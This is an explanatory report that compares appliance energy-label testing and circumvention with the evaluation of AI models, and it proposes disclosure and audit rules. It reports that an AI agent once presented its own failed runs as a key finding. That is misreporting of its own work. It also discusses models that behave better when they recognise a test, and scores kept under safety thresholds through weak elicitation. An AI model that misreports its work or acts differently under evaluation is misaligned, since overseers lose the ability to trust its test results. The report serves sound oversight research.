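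The report draws on a survey of 20,073 people in ten countries who had recently bought a labelled product. More than 90% said the label was easy or very easy to understand, but only 62% said they had used the main energy information, and 37% the symbols for things such as noise. Among recent buyers of large kitchen and laundry appliances who had seen the label, about 90% said it had influenced their decision.

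These are good results for a label, but people were describing their own understanding. Someone can find the letters very easy and still wrongly believe that a C always uses less electricity than a D. The report also cites research based on market data, which is better evidence because it doesn't rely on self-reports. That research suggests that the new scale made buyers willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators than the old one had. Showing both labels together, as happens during the four-month changeover, had no such effect.

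### Saturated benchmarks

AI tests saturate much faster than appliance scales. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) summarises as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have hit a ceiling. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The EU took four to five years to revise each of the labels it reset in 2021, so an AI label that took as long could be useless before it appeared.

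In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and acknowledged that these were the limits of what the tests could measure. Saturation on the hacking test is a safety problem because a next model that was twice as good at breaking into computers would also score 100%, and a chart of the results would wrongly suggest that the risk had not grown.

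A new, harder test solves this but starts a new series. Epoch AI connects old and new tests through the models that took both. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that each model has a single capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and that the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. Suppose model X scores 60% on an old test and model Y 95%. On a new test, Y scores only 20% and a newer model, Z, scores 70%. If α is the same for both tests, and we fix X at 130 points and Y at 150, then Z comes out at about 168. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 99.4% on the old test, which shows why that test had stopped being useful.

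Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI plans to keep both scores fixed as new benchmarks are added, which keeps the series continuous. Other models' scores can still change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares Astra with Fable 5.1, which had 164 points at the time. Fable 5.1 had 166 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A reader who took one model's score from September and another's from October could mistake a revision for a real difference between the models.

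Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found this kind of mistake in comparisons that used an outdated version of another well-known index, on which Anthropic's model won 66 to 61. On the current version, the two models tied at 53.

A linked scale can rank models, but it is a weaker basis for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of degrees Celsius, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as one from 160 to 170.

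Linking results from old and new tests is riskier for safety than for capability. A developer may have trained its latest model against the old attacks but not the new ones, which would make the new test look harder than it is and the link wrong. The safest way to preserve a series is to keep the raw results. Old and new EU labels are rarely comparable because the tests often changed along with the class limits. If a regulator changes only the limits, anyone with the original failure rates can easily recalculate every old grade. If the test has to change too, laboratories can publish the results of both versions in a database, while buyers see only the new grade.

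### Crowding at the limit

Once a limit affects sales, manufacturers aim for it. The economist Sébastien Houde found that American refrigerator models bunch at the efficiency required for the Energy Star label, and that manufacturers charge more for those that qualify. The declared efficiencies of European refrigerators also crowd just inside the class limits, and Timo Goeschl, another economist, checked them for signs of manipulation.

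Bunching just inside a grade limit can happen without cheating. A manufacturer whose refrigerator narrowly misses a D has a good reason to add insulation, which is what the label is meant to encourage. But the manufacturer has little reason to add more than the D requires, and the bunching looks the same whether companies added insulation or reported optimistic figures.

Manufacturers can exploit the verification tolerance, the margin by which an inspector's measurement may differ from the declared value before the product fails. For a refrigerator's yearly consumption, it is 10%. Inspectors test one unit, and if it exceeds the tolerance, they test three more and use the average. Suppose the refrigerator with the reference figure of 250 really uses 215 kilowatt-hours, which makes it an E. The manufacturer declares 199 and gets a D. An inspector who measures 215 has to accept the declared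 value, because the tolerance allows up to 219.

The regulation forbids manufacturers from using the tolerances to declare better values. The tolerances are only for inspectors, and the declared value can't be better than the one in the manufacturer's test report. The EU tightened its wording in 2016 after some suppliers used the tolerances this way. Inspectors can therefore detect a violation by reading the manufacturer's test report, if the report is honest, but not by testing the refrigerator.

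AI tests would need much larger tolerances. Suppose a developer declares a leak rate of 3% and a regulator checks it with 200 new cases. To avoid wrongly failing more than about one honest developer in 20, the regulator has to accept up to 10 leaks, or 5%. But a developer whose true rate is 5% would then pass more than half the time, so it has an incentive to declare 3%.

One remedy is to require developers to declare the upper end of their interval instead of their best estimate. A developer with 6 leaks in 200 cases would declare about 6.4%, while one with 60 leaks in 2,000 would declare just under 4%. Developers would then get a better figure by testing more, whereas a rule based on the best estimate gives them a reason to run a small test and hope for a low result by chance.

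### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks also set thresholds. When a model's dangerous abilities reach one, the company has to add safeguards or delay the release, both of which cost money. We should therefore expect scores to cluster just below these thresholds, which would be more worrying than the same clustering among refrigerators. A refrigerator maker usually has to improve the product to get a better result, but an AI developer can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by putting less effort into eliciting what the model knows, which leaves the model just as dangerous.

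Chance can also put a model's score below a threshold that its true ability exceeds. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a test of 100 questions, and the model's true ability is 52%. It will score below 50% about 31% of the time. If the developer has three such tests, each with different questions, at least one score will fall below the threshold about two-thirds of the time. The company could then discuss the low result at length and find reasons to doubt the other two, without anyone lying.

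Economists can detect bunching among refrigerators because there are so many models. Only a handful of companies release frontier AI models, each company has its own thresholds, and a few scores just under a limit could easily be a coincidence. Regulators probably can't detect this problem statistically, so the rules have to prevent it. A framework could require extra safeguards whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold, and require the company to name its tests in advance and report them all. This would sometimes impose safeguards on a model that didn't need them. For biological weapons, that seems clearly better than failing to impose safeguards on a model that did, though a company may object if two percentage points delay its release by six months.

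Thresholds can also change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. A report that a model is "below the threshold" should always include the policy's version number and the model's score, so that readers can see how close the model was and whether the threshold has changed since.

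### One grade or several

Buyers would like a single grade for the whole model. The best argument for one comes from capability tests, where models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so averaging the scores loses relatively little information.

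An overall score can hide the information a particular buyer needs. Lee reports that on Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but described it as bad at software engineering.

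A high index score also doesn't show whether a model's work is good enough to use. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own office, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and its staff check the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failed task, because a manager would send the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

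GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65% in that October round. A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

The October round had only 11 tasks, so one task could noticeably change the average, and one organisation set both the tasks and the standards. The tie at 65% is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good at office work. The two rounds are better evidence that a model can lead an index and still fall short of what an employer needs. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but removing the easiest task lowers a model's average even if the model hasn't changed.

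A single grade is harder to defend for safety. Nobody has shown that resistance to prompt injection goes along with refusing to help with biological weapons, and failures differ enormously in severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Here are invented scores out of 100, where higher is safer:

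| | Prompt injection | Privacy | Biological weapons | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 60 | 83 | 60 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A has the higher average score, but B's lowest score is higher than A's. Grading by the lowest score is more cautious, but it puts developers who publish more tests at a disadvantage, because each test is another chance of a bad result. It would also steer the bank towards B, even though A is better for reading email.

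Separate results avoid this, and they can be simple. The refrigerator label has one letter for energy and another for noise, and shoppers decide how much the noise matters to them. An AI label could have a separate line for each risk, with the interval and the date of the test. The bank could then set its own limit for leaks, reject any agent whose interval goes above it, and choose among the rest by how much of the work they complete.

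## Detecting and preventing gaming

The bank's limit on leaks will protect its customers only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test and the developer published all the results that matter. Appliance makers have given buyers reasons to doubt both. What people tend to call cheating covers four practices that need different remedies.

| Practice | With appliances | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
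| Breaking the rules | A refrigerator contains a banned device that cuts its consumption under test | A developer publishes results for a different version from the one it names |
| Designing for the test | A washing machine is most efficient at exactly the loads that laboratories use | A developer trains a model on material much like a public safety test |
| Exploiting an unrealistic test | A refrigerator gets credit for a display that turns off only when nobody opens the door | A developer tests an agent on one short email at a time, as the rules allow |
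| Choosing what to report | A manufacturer measures a specially prepared unit | A developer tests ten versions and publishes the best score |

Only the first is clearly an offence. Designing for the test can benefit buyers, and it does harm only when the improvement disappears outside the laboratory.

### What counts as circumvention

Circumvention means making a product perform better under test than in use, through its design or through instructions to the laboratory. The EU's legal definition is narrower, and its ecodesign rules from 2019 banned products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" that then automatically change their performance to get a better result. Article 6 (*Circumvention*) of the dishwasher rules also restricts software updates that make a machine use more energy or water. To enforce the ban on test detection, an authority has to show that the product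 detects the test, that it reacts automatically, and that the manufacturer intended to get a better result.

*Approaches to address circumvention of ecodesign and energy label requirements*, by Tait and Spiliotopoulos, quotes guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products. The guidance covers any device, software or part that "alters the appliance operating characteristics during any test procedure" and makes the results unrepresentative of normal use under comparable conditions, regardless of motive. But it describes such a device as saving energy only during the test, so a feature that also works at home on a few days a year could fall outside the definition.

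ANTICSS, a research project the EU funded from 2018 to 2021 after the Volkswagen diesel scandal, proposed a broader definition. It includes settings and instructions that apply only in the laboratory, and products that change their performance soon after the customer starts using them. The table applies the wording of each definition to four examples.

| Example | EU article of 2019 | IEC guidance | ANTICSS |
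|---|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the test and cuts consumption | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A machine runs efficiently for its first 50 cycles, then changes | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Instructions tell only laboratories to remove a rack | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A feature saves energy in the test and on rare occasions at home | Probably not covered | Not covered | A "jeopardy effect", meaning a loophole |

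The narrow definition therefore misses the simplest trick, which is to give the laboratory written instructions, even though it covers the most sophisticated one. The EU has since replaced its general ecodesign law with *Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024), which has an article on preventing circumvention, so some of these gaps may close.

### LG's refrigerators

In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice found that an LG refrigerator used 876 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, 19% more than the 738 on its label, as the trade journalist Avenell reported. Choice's *LG fridges* explains that LG had based the label on an energy-saving mode that switched on under certain conditions, including those of the test. The mode also saved energy while the owners were on holiday, but it let the freezer's temperature vary enough to harm the quality of the food.

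CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers* reports that LG repeated the test with the mode disabled and got 820 kilowatt-hours. The mode therefore accounts for about 82 of the 138 kilowatt-hours between the label and Choice's result. The other 56 could come from differences between laboratories or individual refrigerators. Even in this fairly clear case, the outside measurement overstated the effect, and isolating it required a second test with only the mode changed.

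Choice thought the refrigerators contained a type of device that had been illegal since 2007. According to Dynamic Business, LG's marketing director said the company hadn't deliberately broken the law. Buyers got a remedy even though nobody settled that dispute. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) was concerned that the label might have misled people and that LG's own checks had missed the problem. LG offered compensation, which Avenell put at $331, and made court-enforceable promises to disable energy-saving features during tests and to test more of its products.

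Because the mode was useful when people were on holiday, the case was difficult to handle under a definition like the IEC's. A useful feature can still make a label misleading if it runs throughout the test but rarely in people's kitchens.

### Twenty appliances tested twice

CLASP's *Closing the ‘Reality Gap’* summarises an 18-month project in which four non-profit groups looked for similar problems in Europe. They bought seven televisions, ten refrigerators and freezers, and three dishwashers, and ran both the official tests and altered versions of them. The full report, by Baton, Scholand and colleagues, came out in June 2017.

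The official television test used a ten-minute video from 2007 that cut to a new scene every 2.3 seconds on average, much faster than most programmes. Researchers made another video with the same average brightness and fewer cuts. On six of the seven televisions they tested, power use changed by between −6% and +10%. On the seventh, it rose 47%, from 130 watts to 191. That rise is suspicious because the results from the other six show that the new video wasn't simply harder to display.

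Refrigerators are officially tested with their doors shut. When the researchers opened the doors just long enough for the light to come on, eight of the ten refrigerators showed no noticeable effect. One started an extra defrosting cycle, and another used over 30% more power for more than 24 hours. The dishwasher results gave no grounds for suspicion. The machines used up to 73% more energy on other programmes than on the official "eco" one, but an intensive wash is expected to use more.

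Newspapers had trouble distinguishing these findings. *'Appliancegate' on the horizon?* (Hall, 2017) led with appliances using up to double the energy stated on their labels. The largest increase, 130%, came from a television showing a more demanding picture format that the official test didn't cover. That is a good reason to update the test, but it isn't evidence that the television recognised when it was being tested. Francisco Zuloaga, a consultant to one of the groups, told Hall that they couldn't prove any product contained a defeat device, and that comparisons with the diesel scandal went too far. The manufacturers' association replied that some programmes use less energy than the figure on the label, and that a label can't cover them all.

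The tests covered one unit of each model, so a faulty television could have produced the 47%. The groups passed their suspicious cases to the authorities and didn't name the brands.

Tait and Spiliotopoulos argue that an unrealistic test doesn't make competition unfair as long as every supplier follows it in good faith. That would be right if realistic conditions raised every product's figure by the same proportion. Baton and colleagues estimated consumption with two hours of occasional door openings in every 12, and the increase ranged from under 1% to nearly half. Working back from their percentages, two of the refrigerator-freezers swap places:

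| | Official test, doors shut | With door openings |
|---|---|---|
| Model I | 54 watts | 56 watts |
| Model J | 52 watts | 77 watts |

Model J looks slightly more efficient in the laboratory but would use over a third more electricity in a home. This can happen without anyone cheating. A buyer comparing two AI agents has the same problem if the common test uses a short inbox and one agent performs much worse than the other with a long one.

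### One changed condition

ANTICSS developed this kind of testing into a method. Its nineteen partners from eight countries included laboratories, research institutes and the authorities that inspect products. The final report, Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), points out that the official test is almost useless for detecting circumvention, because a manipulated product performs well under exactly the conditions of that test.

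The laboratories therefore kept the official test and changed only the condition they suspected, such as the room temperature or the weight of the laundry. The change was small and shouldn't have affected the result much, so if the result moved by more than the verification tolerance, the team looked for an explanation. If they found none, they treated the shift as a sign of possible circumvention.

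The clearest example was a washing machine with a 10-kilogram capacity. The official test uses a full load and a half load, so the laboratory tested it with other load sizes.

| Load (kg) | 3 | 4 | 5 (official) | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 10 (official) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at 60°C (kWh) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

One extra kilogram of laundry raised the machine's energy use by 73%, and energy use then fell as the load grew further. Both official test loads were at low points in energy use. The team still couldn't tell whether this was circumvention, which it would be if a sensor had been programmed to respond to the exact test loads. The machine might instead have run efficiently at around 5 and 10 kilograms for everyone, in which case some customers benefited.

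The project had asked 278 experts for suspicious cases and received 39. It set aside 21 as duplicates, ordinary breaches of the rules or nothing wrong, and kept 18. It then tested 24 models in eight product categories. One showed circumvention, and five were borderline:

- The dishwasher that counted as circumvention held 16 place settings in the official test and 12 as delivered, because instructions for laboratories alone said to take out a rack and rearrange other parts. Energy use per place setting was 29% higher without those instructions.
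- Two ovens had a yoghurt recipe in the manual that required removing the shelf supports. This let the laboratory measure the oven without them, and in the published example it added 9 litres to the volume.
- Another oven dropped from 190°C to 89°C during the energy measurement and warmed up again in time for the temperature measurement.
- A refrigerator turned off its display after 24 hours without a door opening. Counting the display would have moved it from A+++ to A++.
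- The washing machine was the fifth borderline case.

The team chose models it already suspected and favoured those with high efficiency grades, so six out of 24 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The project estimated the climate damage at 13,300 to 201,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The lowest estimate assumed that 5% of products behaved this way where the project had no data on the share.

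The method also has less support than the washing machine case implies. In *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards*, Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues acknowledge that the project never showed that its altered tests were repeatable or directly comparable with the official ones. The refrigerator result came partly from a calculation that assumed owners are away for 20 days a year. Finding the yoghurt recipe depended more on careful reading than on a new test.

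A suspicious feature isn't enough to show that a manufacturer gamed a test. One television dimmed its screen during the fast-moving official video, and its power use fell from about 95 watts to 85. But the manufacturer had declared 110 watts, so the dimming didn't improve the label, and ANTICSS cleared the model. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it found that its agent behaved unusually well in a test and declared the worse figure from a more realistic test.

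The project made four main recommendations to lawmakers and standards bodies:

- Extend the legal ban to laboratory-only settings and to changes shortly after purchase.
- Specify when manufacturers may give laboratories special instructions.
- Let authorities use altered tests as evidence.
- Check laws and standards regularly for loopholes.

The third matters most for AI because an authority that can rely only on the published test can't act on what the altered one reveals. In similar guidance, the IEC suggests warning manufacturers that laboratories may run additional tests, without specifying which.

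### When a model recognises a test

A language model may recognise a test because it has read about AI evaluations, or because an invented company in the scenario has an implausible name. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have several ways to measure it.

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down, so the true share of tests it recognises could be higher than the search shows.

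Another way to find out whether models can recognize tests is to ask them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not notice it during ordinary work.

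Developers can also look inside the model. For its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is closer to LG's second test, since the developer changes one thing and watches the result. But suppressing that activity may also affect the model in other ways, so reduced awareness of being tested may not explain the whole increase.

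How much could awareness hide? Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognises the test in a share *a* of them, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is then

1% ÷ (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 50.6%, the higher of Apollo's two figures for Astra, the rate is about 2%, a smaller correction than the headline might suggest. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and mostly doesn't mention it, the rate is 20%. Unstated awareness is therefore the greater problem, and finding few remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning isn't very reassuring.

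A report should give the share of runs in which the model appeared to recognise the test, how the developer measured this, and the rate of misbehaviour with and without such recognition. Suppose the model misbehaves in 0.4% of the runs where it mentions a test and 3.6% of the others. It may behave better because it recognises the test, or the crude scenarios that are easy to recognise as tests may also be the easiest to handle well. Running the same scenario with and without the detail that looks artificial would help to distinguish these explanations.

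### Varying the test for AI

ANTICSS's method carries over well to AI agents, and varying a test costs much less than buying three ovens. A laboratory testing the bank's agent could change the order of the emails, the company's name or the wording of the task, while keeping the hidden instructions the same. None of these changes should affect whether the agent leaks messages.

Deciding what counts as an unexplained jump is difficult. Engineers know roughly how a washing machine's energy use should change with the load, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models. Their scores often shift for reasons other than gaming, such as the changes of question format that Gringras studied. A laboratory that treated every such shift as gaming would accuse nearly every developer.

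As the television tests suggest, the laboratory can get round this by running the same variations on several models and looking for one that reacts differently. Suppose agent A leaks in 3% of 200 cases on the published test and 9% of 200 on a varied one. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, the rise is 6 points plus or minus 4.6, so it probably isn't due to chance. If five other agents' rates also rise by about 6 points, the varied test is harder, but if their rates hardly change, agent A's rise needs another explanation.

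The laboratory can also check whether the published version is always the one on which the agent does best, as the official loads were for the washing machine. Suppose it writes 19 variations that are as hard as the original. If there is nothing special about the original for this agent, the chance that it gives the best of the 20 results is only one in 20. (With few leaks there will be ties, so this works better for tests with many failures.)

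Variation makes comparison harder, however, because agents that face different emails aren't taking the same test. Tait (2019), in *Circumvention and efforts to reduce it*, describes the same dilemma for appliances, where making a test more precise makes it easier to repeat but also easier to detect. A common rule could keep the fixed inbox of 300 emails for comparing agents and add a smaller set of variations, chosen at random and kept secret until the test, to check whether the fixed result can be trusted. The report would show both figures, since averaging them would hide any gap between them.

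### Intent

Requiring proof of intent works badly for AI models. A developer may train a model by rewarding good behaviour in thousands of artificial scenarios. The model could learn to behave well generally, or only in situations that resemble those scenarios. Both outcomes would earn the same rewards, and the developer might not know which it had got. In the second case, no engineer would have designed the model to detect tests, so wording like the EU's 2019 article would probably not apply, even though the bank would be no safer than if someone had done it on purpose.

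Tait and Spiliotopoulos think that authorities shouldn't have to prove intent, even for appliances. Otherwise a manufacturer can always say that a smart control was meant for something else and lowered consumption during the test by accident. They point to the United States, where the Department of Energy requires a refrigerator to behave under test as it would in typical room conditions. A manufacturer whose product behaves differently has to explain why and ask for a waiver.

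A similar duty would suit AI developers. If a developer finds that its model behaves better in tests than in use, or better when it recognises a test, it should publish the gap and explain it as far as it can. Regulators could reserve penalties for developers that created the gap deliberately or concealed it. Correcting the published figure shouldn't have to wait for a decision on penalties, just as LG's customers didn't have to wait for a finding about LG's motives.

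This rule has two problems. Tait and Spiliotopoulos warn that a rule based on typical use is hard to enforce when nobody can define typical use, and language models have far more uses than refrigerators do. The duty would also fall hardest on developers that look for a gap, since those that never check have nothing to publish. The rule should therefore require every developer to run the same check. The diesel scandal shows the risk of relying on people to look. According to Tait, officials acknowledged in 2007 that defeat devices might exist in cars, but no authority searched for them until September 2015.

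### Private variants

A developer can also get a flattering score from a realistic test by taking it many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not safety, but choosing the best of several scores can inflate the results of any test.

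Suppose a developer makes ten versions of an agent, all with a true leak rate of 5%, and tests each on 200 cases. By chance, some versions will leak less often than others in testing. If the developer publishes only the lowest rate, it will report about 2.8% on average, even though the agent is no safer than before. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this selection because it assumes a single test.

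Rules should not forbid developers from testing several versions, since that is how they improve their models. One version may really be the safest of the ten. But the developer should test the chosen version again on fresh cases and publish that result, because the score that led to its selection may have been high partly by chance. The report should also say how many versions the developer tested and how it chose among them. The same applies when a developer runs one version repeatedly, or tries ten graders or ten definitions of a leak.

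Tait and Spiliotopoulos describe a related practice among appliance makers, who prepare "golden" products for the test that don't represent what the factory produces. The equivalent in AI is giving evaluators a special version of a model. Naming the tested checkpoint only helps if someone can confirm that customers receive the same one, and the outside inspectors should check this.

### Questions the model has seen

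Training data comes largely from the internet, and so do many test questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, its score measures memory as well as ability. Suppose a model could correctly answer half the questions on a 100-question test without having seen any of them, but it has memorized the answers to 20 of the 100 from its training data. It will score about 60%.

Contamination can make a model look more or less safe than it is, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous chemistry, it makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous. On a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, it makes the model look safer, because the model has already seen the requests and the approved refusals. The second error is worse for the bank. It is also harder to distinguish from legitimate safety training, because developers are supposed to teach their models to refuse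 such requests. The model's safety depends on whether it also refuses requests it hasn't seen.

Developers can search their training data for the test questions, and should report how they searched and what they found. An exact search will miss translations and paraphrases, so finding no matches is only weak evidence that the questions are absent. A better check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare scores on the old and new sets. The new questions may be harder by accident, but running them on several models would reveal this.

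Keeping the questions private, as Scale AI does with DualChem, prevents most accidental contamination, but it doesn't help if the company being tested runs the model on its own servers and keeps a copy of what evaluators send. The report should state what the company agreed to do with those copies. If it also gives the dates when the test became public and when the developer stopped collecting training data, readers can at least tell whether the training data could have included the test.

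### Missing and outdated comparisons

Leaving things out is the least technical form of gaming, and a developer can do it without meaning to mislead. Google DeepMind's biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro looked less worrying without human scores beside them. Comparisons with rivals can also become outdated, as one did for Astra and Fable 5.1.

A missing test is harder to notice than a missing comparison. If last year's report included ten safety tests and this year's has nine, the tenth may have become too easy to be useful or produced an embarrassing result. Anthropic rightly explained in advance why it would drop a biology benchmark, but someone reading only the later report would still not know that a test had been dropped. Each report should therefore list the tests the developer has added, changed or dropped since the last one.

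A list of every experiment would run to thousands of entries and make the important ones hard to find. A developer could reasonably limit the list to the tests that, before seeing the results, it planned to use as evidence for its safety claims, plus any it added later. If publishing the plan in advance would reveal too much about an unreleased model, the developer could file it with a third party.

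### Signs that call for questions

None of the signs below shows that a developer has gamed a test, and most have innocent explanations. An honest developer should usually be able to supply the missing information quickly, and the bank can ask for it before signing a contract.

| Sign in the report | Disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour is rare, but the report doesn't mention evaluation awareness | How often the model appeared to recognise the test, how the developer measured this, and results with and without recognition |
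| All the results come from one fixed, public test | Results on varied versions, with the same variations run on other models |
| The tested version has a different name, date or settings from the product | The exact version customers receive, the reason for the difference, and a retest of the product |
| Outside testers received special instructions | The instructions, the reason for them, and the result without them |
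| A safeguard works throughout the test but may rarely operate in use | How often it operates for real customers, and the result when it doesn't |
| The report gives a "best" score or doesn't say how many versions the developer tried | The number of versions and runs, how the developer chose, and a retest on fresh cases |
| The test was public before training ended | How the developer searched for the questions in its training data, and the score on new questions |
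| A test from the previous report has disappeared | The reason, and the latest result if the developer ran it |
| The only comparisons are with the developer's own models or with old versions of rivals | Scores for current rivals and human experts, with versions and dates |
| A score falls just inside a limit | The interval, the tests planned in advance, and all their results |

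## Checking the disclosures and enforcing the rules

A developer can answer all of the bank's questions and still be wrong, by accident or on purpose, so someone else has to check the answers. Makers of appliances and building products have faced outside checks for decades, and some of these checks catch much more than others.

### Checks on appliances and building products

The EU's energy labels rely on self-declaration. A manufacturer tests its own refrigerator, enters the results in an EU product database and starts selling. Shoppers can search part of the database, and national inspectors can also see the technical documents that support the label. The inspectors have a laboratory retest some models each year, but most are never retested. In 2020, the European Court of Auditors reported the Commission's estimate that 10% to 25% of products on the market did not comply with the efficiency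 or labelling rules.

Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient products, used to run mostly on trust as well. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff had covertly tested the programme by inventing four companies and seeking the label for 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock, rejected two and never replied about the other three. Real companies then tried to buy from two of the invented firms because Energy Star listed those firms as partners.

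The fake products got through mainly because nobody checked the energy figures. The programme required outside verification for only four of the 20 products, and the controls worked in the two cases where Energy Star had chosen the verifier. Since 2011, manufacturers have had to have their products tested by a laboratory that the Environmental Protection Agency recognises, and a separate certification body reviews the results before a product can carry the label.

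For an environmental product declaration, an independent verifier reads the calculation and the documents behind it, usually without measuring anything at the factory.

| | EU energy label | Energy Star since 2011 | Environmental declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker looks at | A sample of products already on sale | Laboratory results for every model, then a sample of products | The calculation and its data |
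| Who pays | The public, though authorities can often recover the cost from a supplier that fails | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| How often | Whenever inspectors pick the model, which may be never | Before sale, with at least 10% of models retested each year | Before publication, then usually after five years |
| What it misses | False figures for models that nobody picks | Specially prepared units, unless the model is in the retested sample | False data from the factory, and a flattering choice of rules |

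### The same checks for AI

Most figures in a model report get none of these checks. Outside groups such as Gray Swan and Apollo Research run some tests, but hardly anyone repeats the developer's own.

In one respect, inspection after release would work better for AI than for refrigerators. Shops sell thousands of refrigerator models, while only a handful of companies release frontier models, so one well-equipped office could test them all. Inspectors could use ordinary customer accounts, much as they take refrigerators from shops, to avoid getting a specially prepared version. However, a developer that monitors its accounts may ban one that sends hundreds of attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", which protect people who test in good faith and follow established practice. The developer would also have to keep the tested version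 available to inspectors for perhaps six months, so that it could not blame any discrepancy on an update.

Inspection after release is too late for some risks. An authority that finds a false energy figure can still order a correction, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A claim that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon therefore needs an outside check before release. But a certificate issued for the bank's agent before release could be out of date as soon as the developer changed the filter.

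Reviewing the calculation is the cheapest check. A reviewer with the raw results could notice missing runs or a score that came from the wrong checkpoint. They might also have caught the misconfigured evaluation that forced OpenAI to correct Astra's health scores. But a paperwork review can't detect invented data, and the alarm clock would have passed one if its paperwork had been in order. A reasonable rule would require a review of every safety figure a developer advertises, have an inspector rerun the tests behind a sample of them, and reserve pre-release certification for catastrophic risks.

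### Assurance levels and audit cards

When an outsider checks a developer, readers need to know how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the whole company.

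Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about something important, so no audit available today can do that. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is. A developer might well market "level 2" as a safety grade, even though a model audited at level 2 could be less safe than one audited at level 1.

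Because AI products change often, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, deal with what auditors should write down. An audit card justifies the auditor's choices, gives the assumptions and limitations, and covers six topics:

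- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record.
- What they evaluated, and what would make the findings obsolete.
- How they did it.
- What access, time, computing power and money they had.
- How the developer chose them and who paid.
- Who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected.

Twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 received a score on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. They did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but badly on access (0.35) and worst on selection and payment (0.15). Only three reports gave any information on selection and payment, all from developers describing their own models. The seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, all scored zero on this item.

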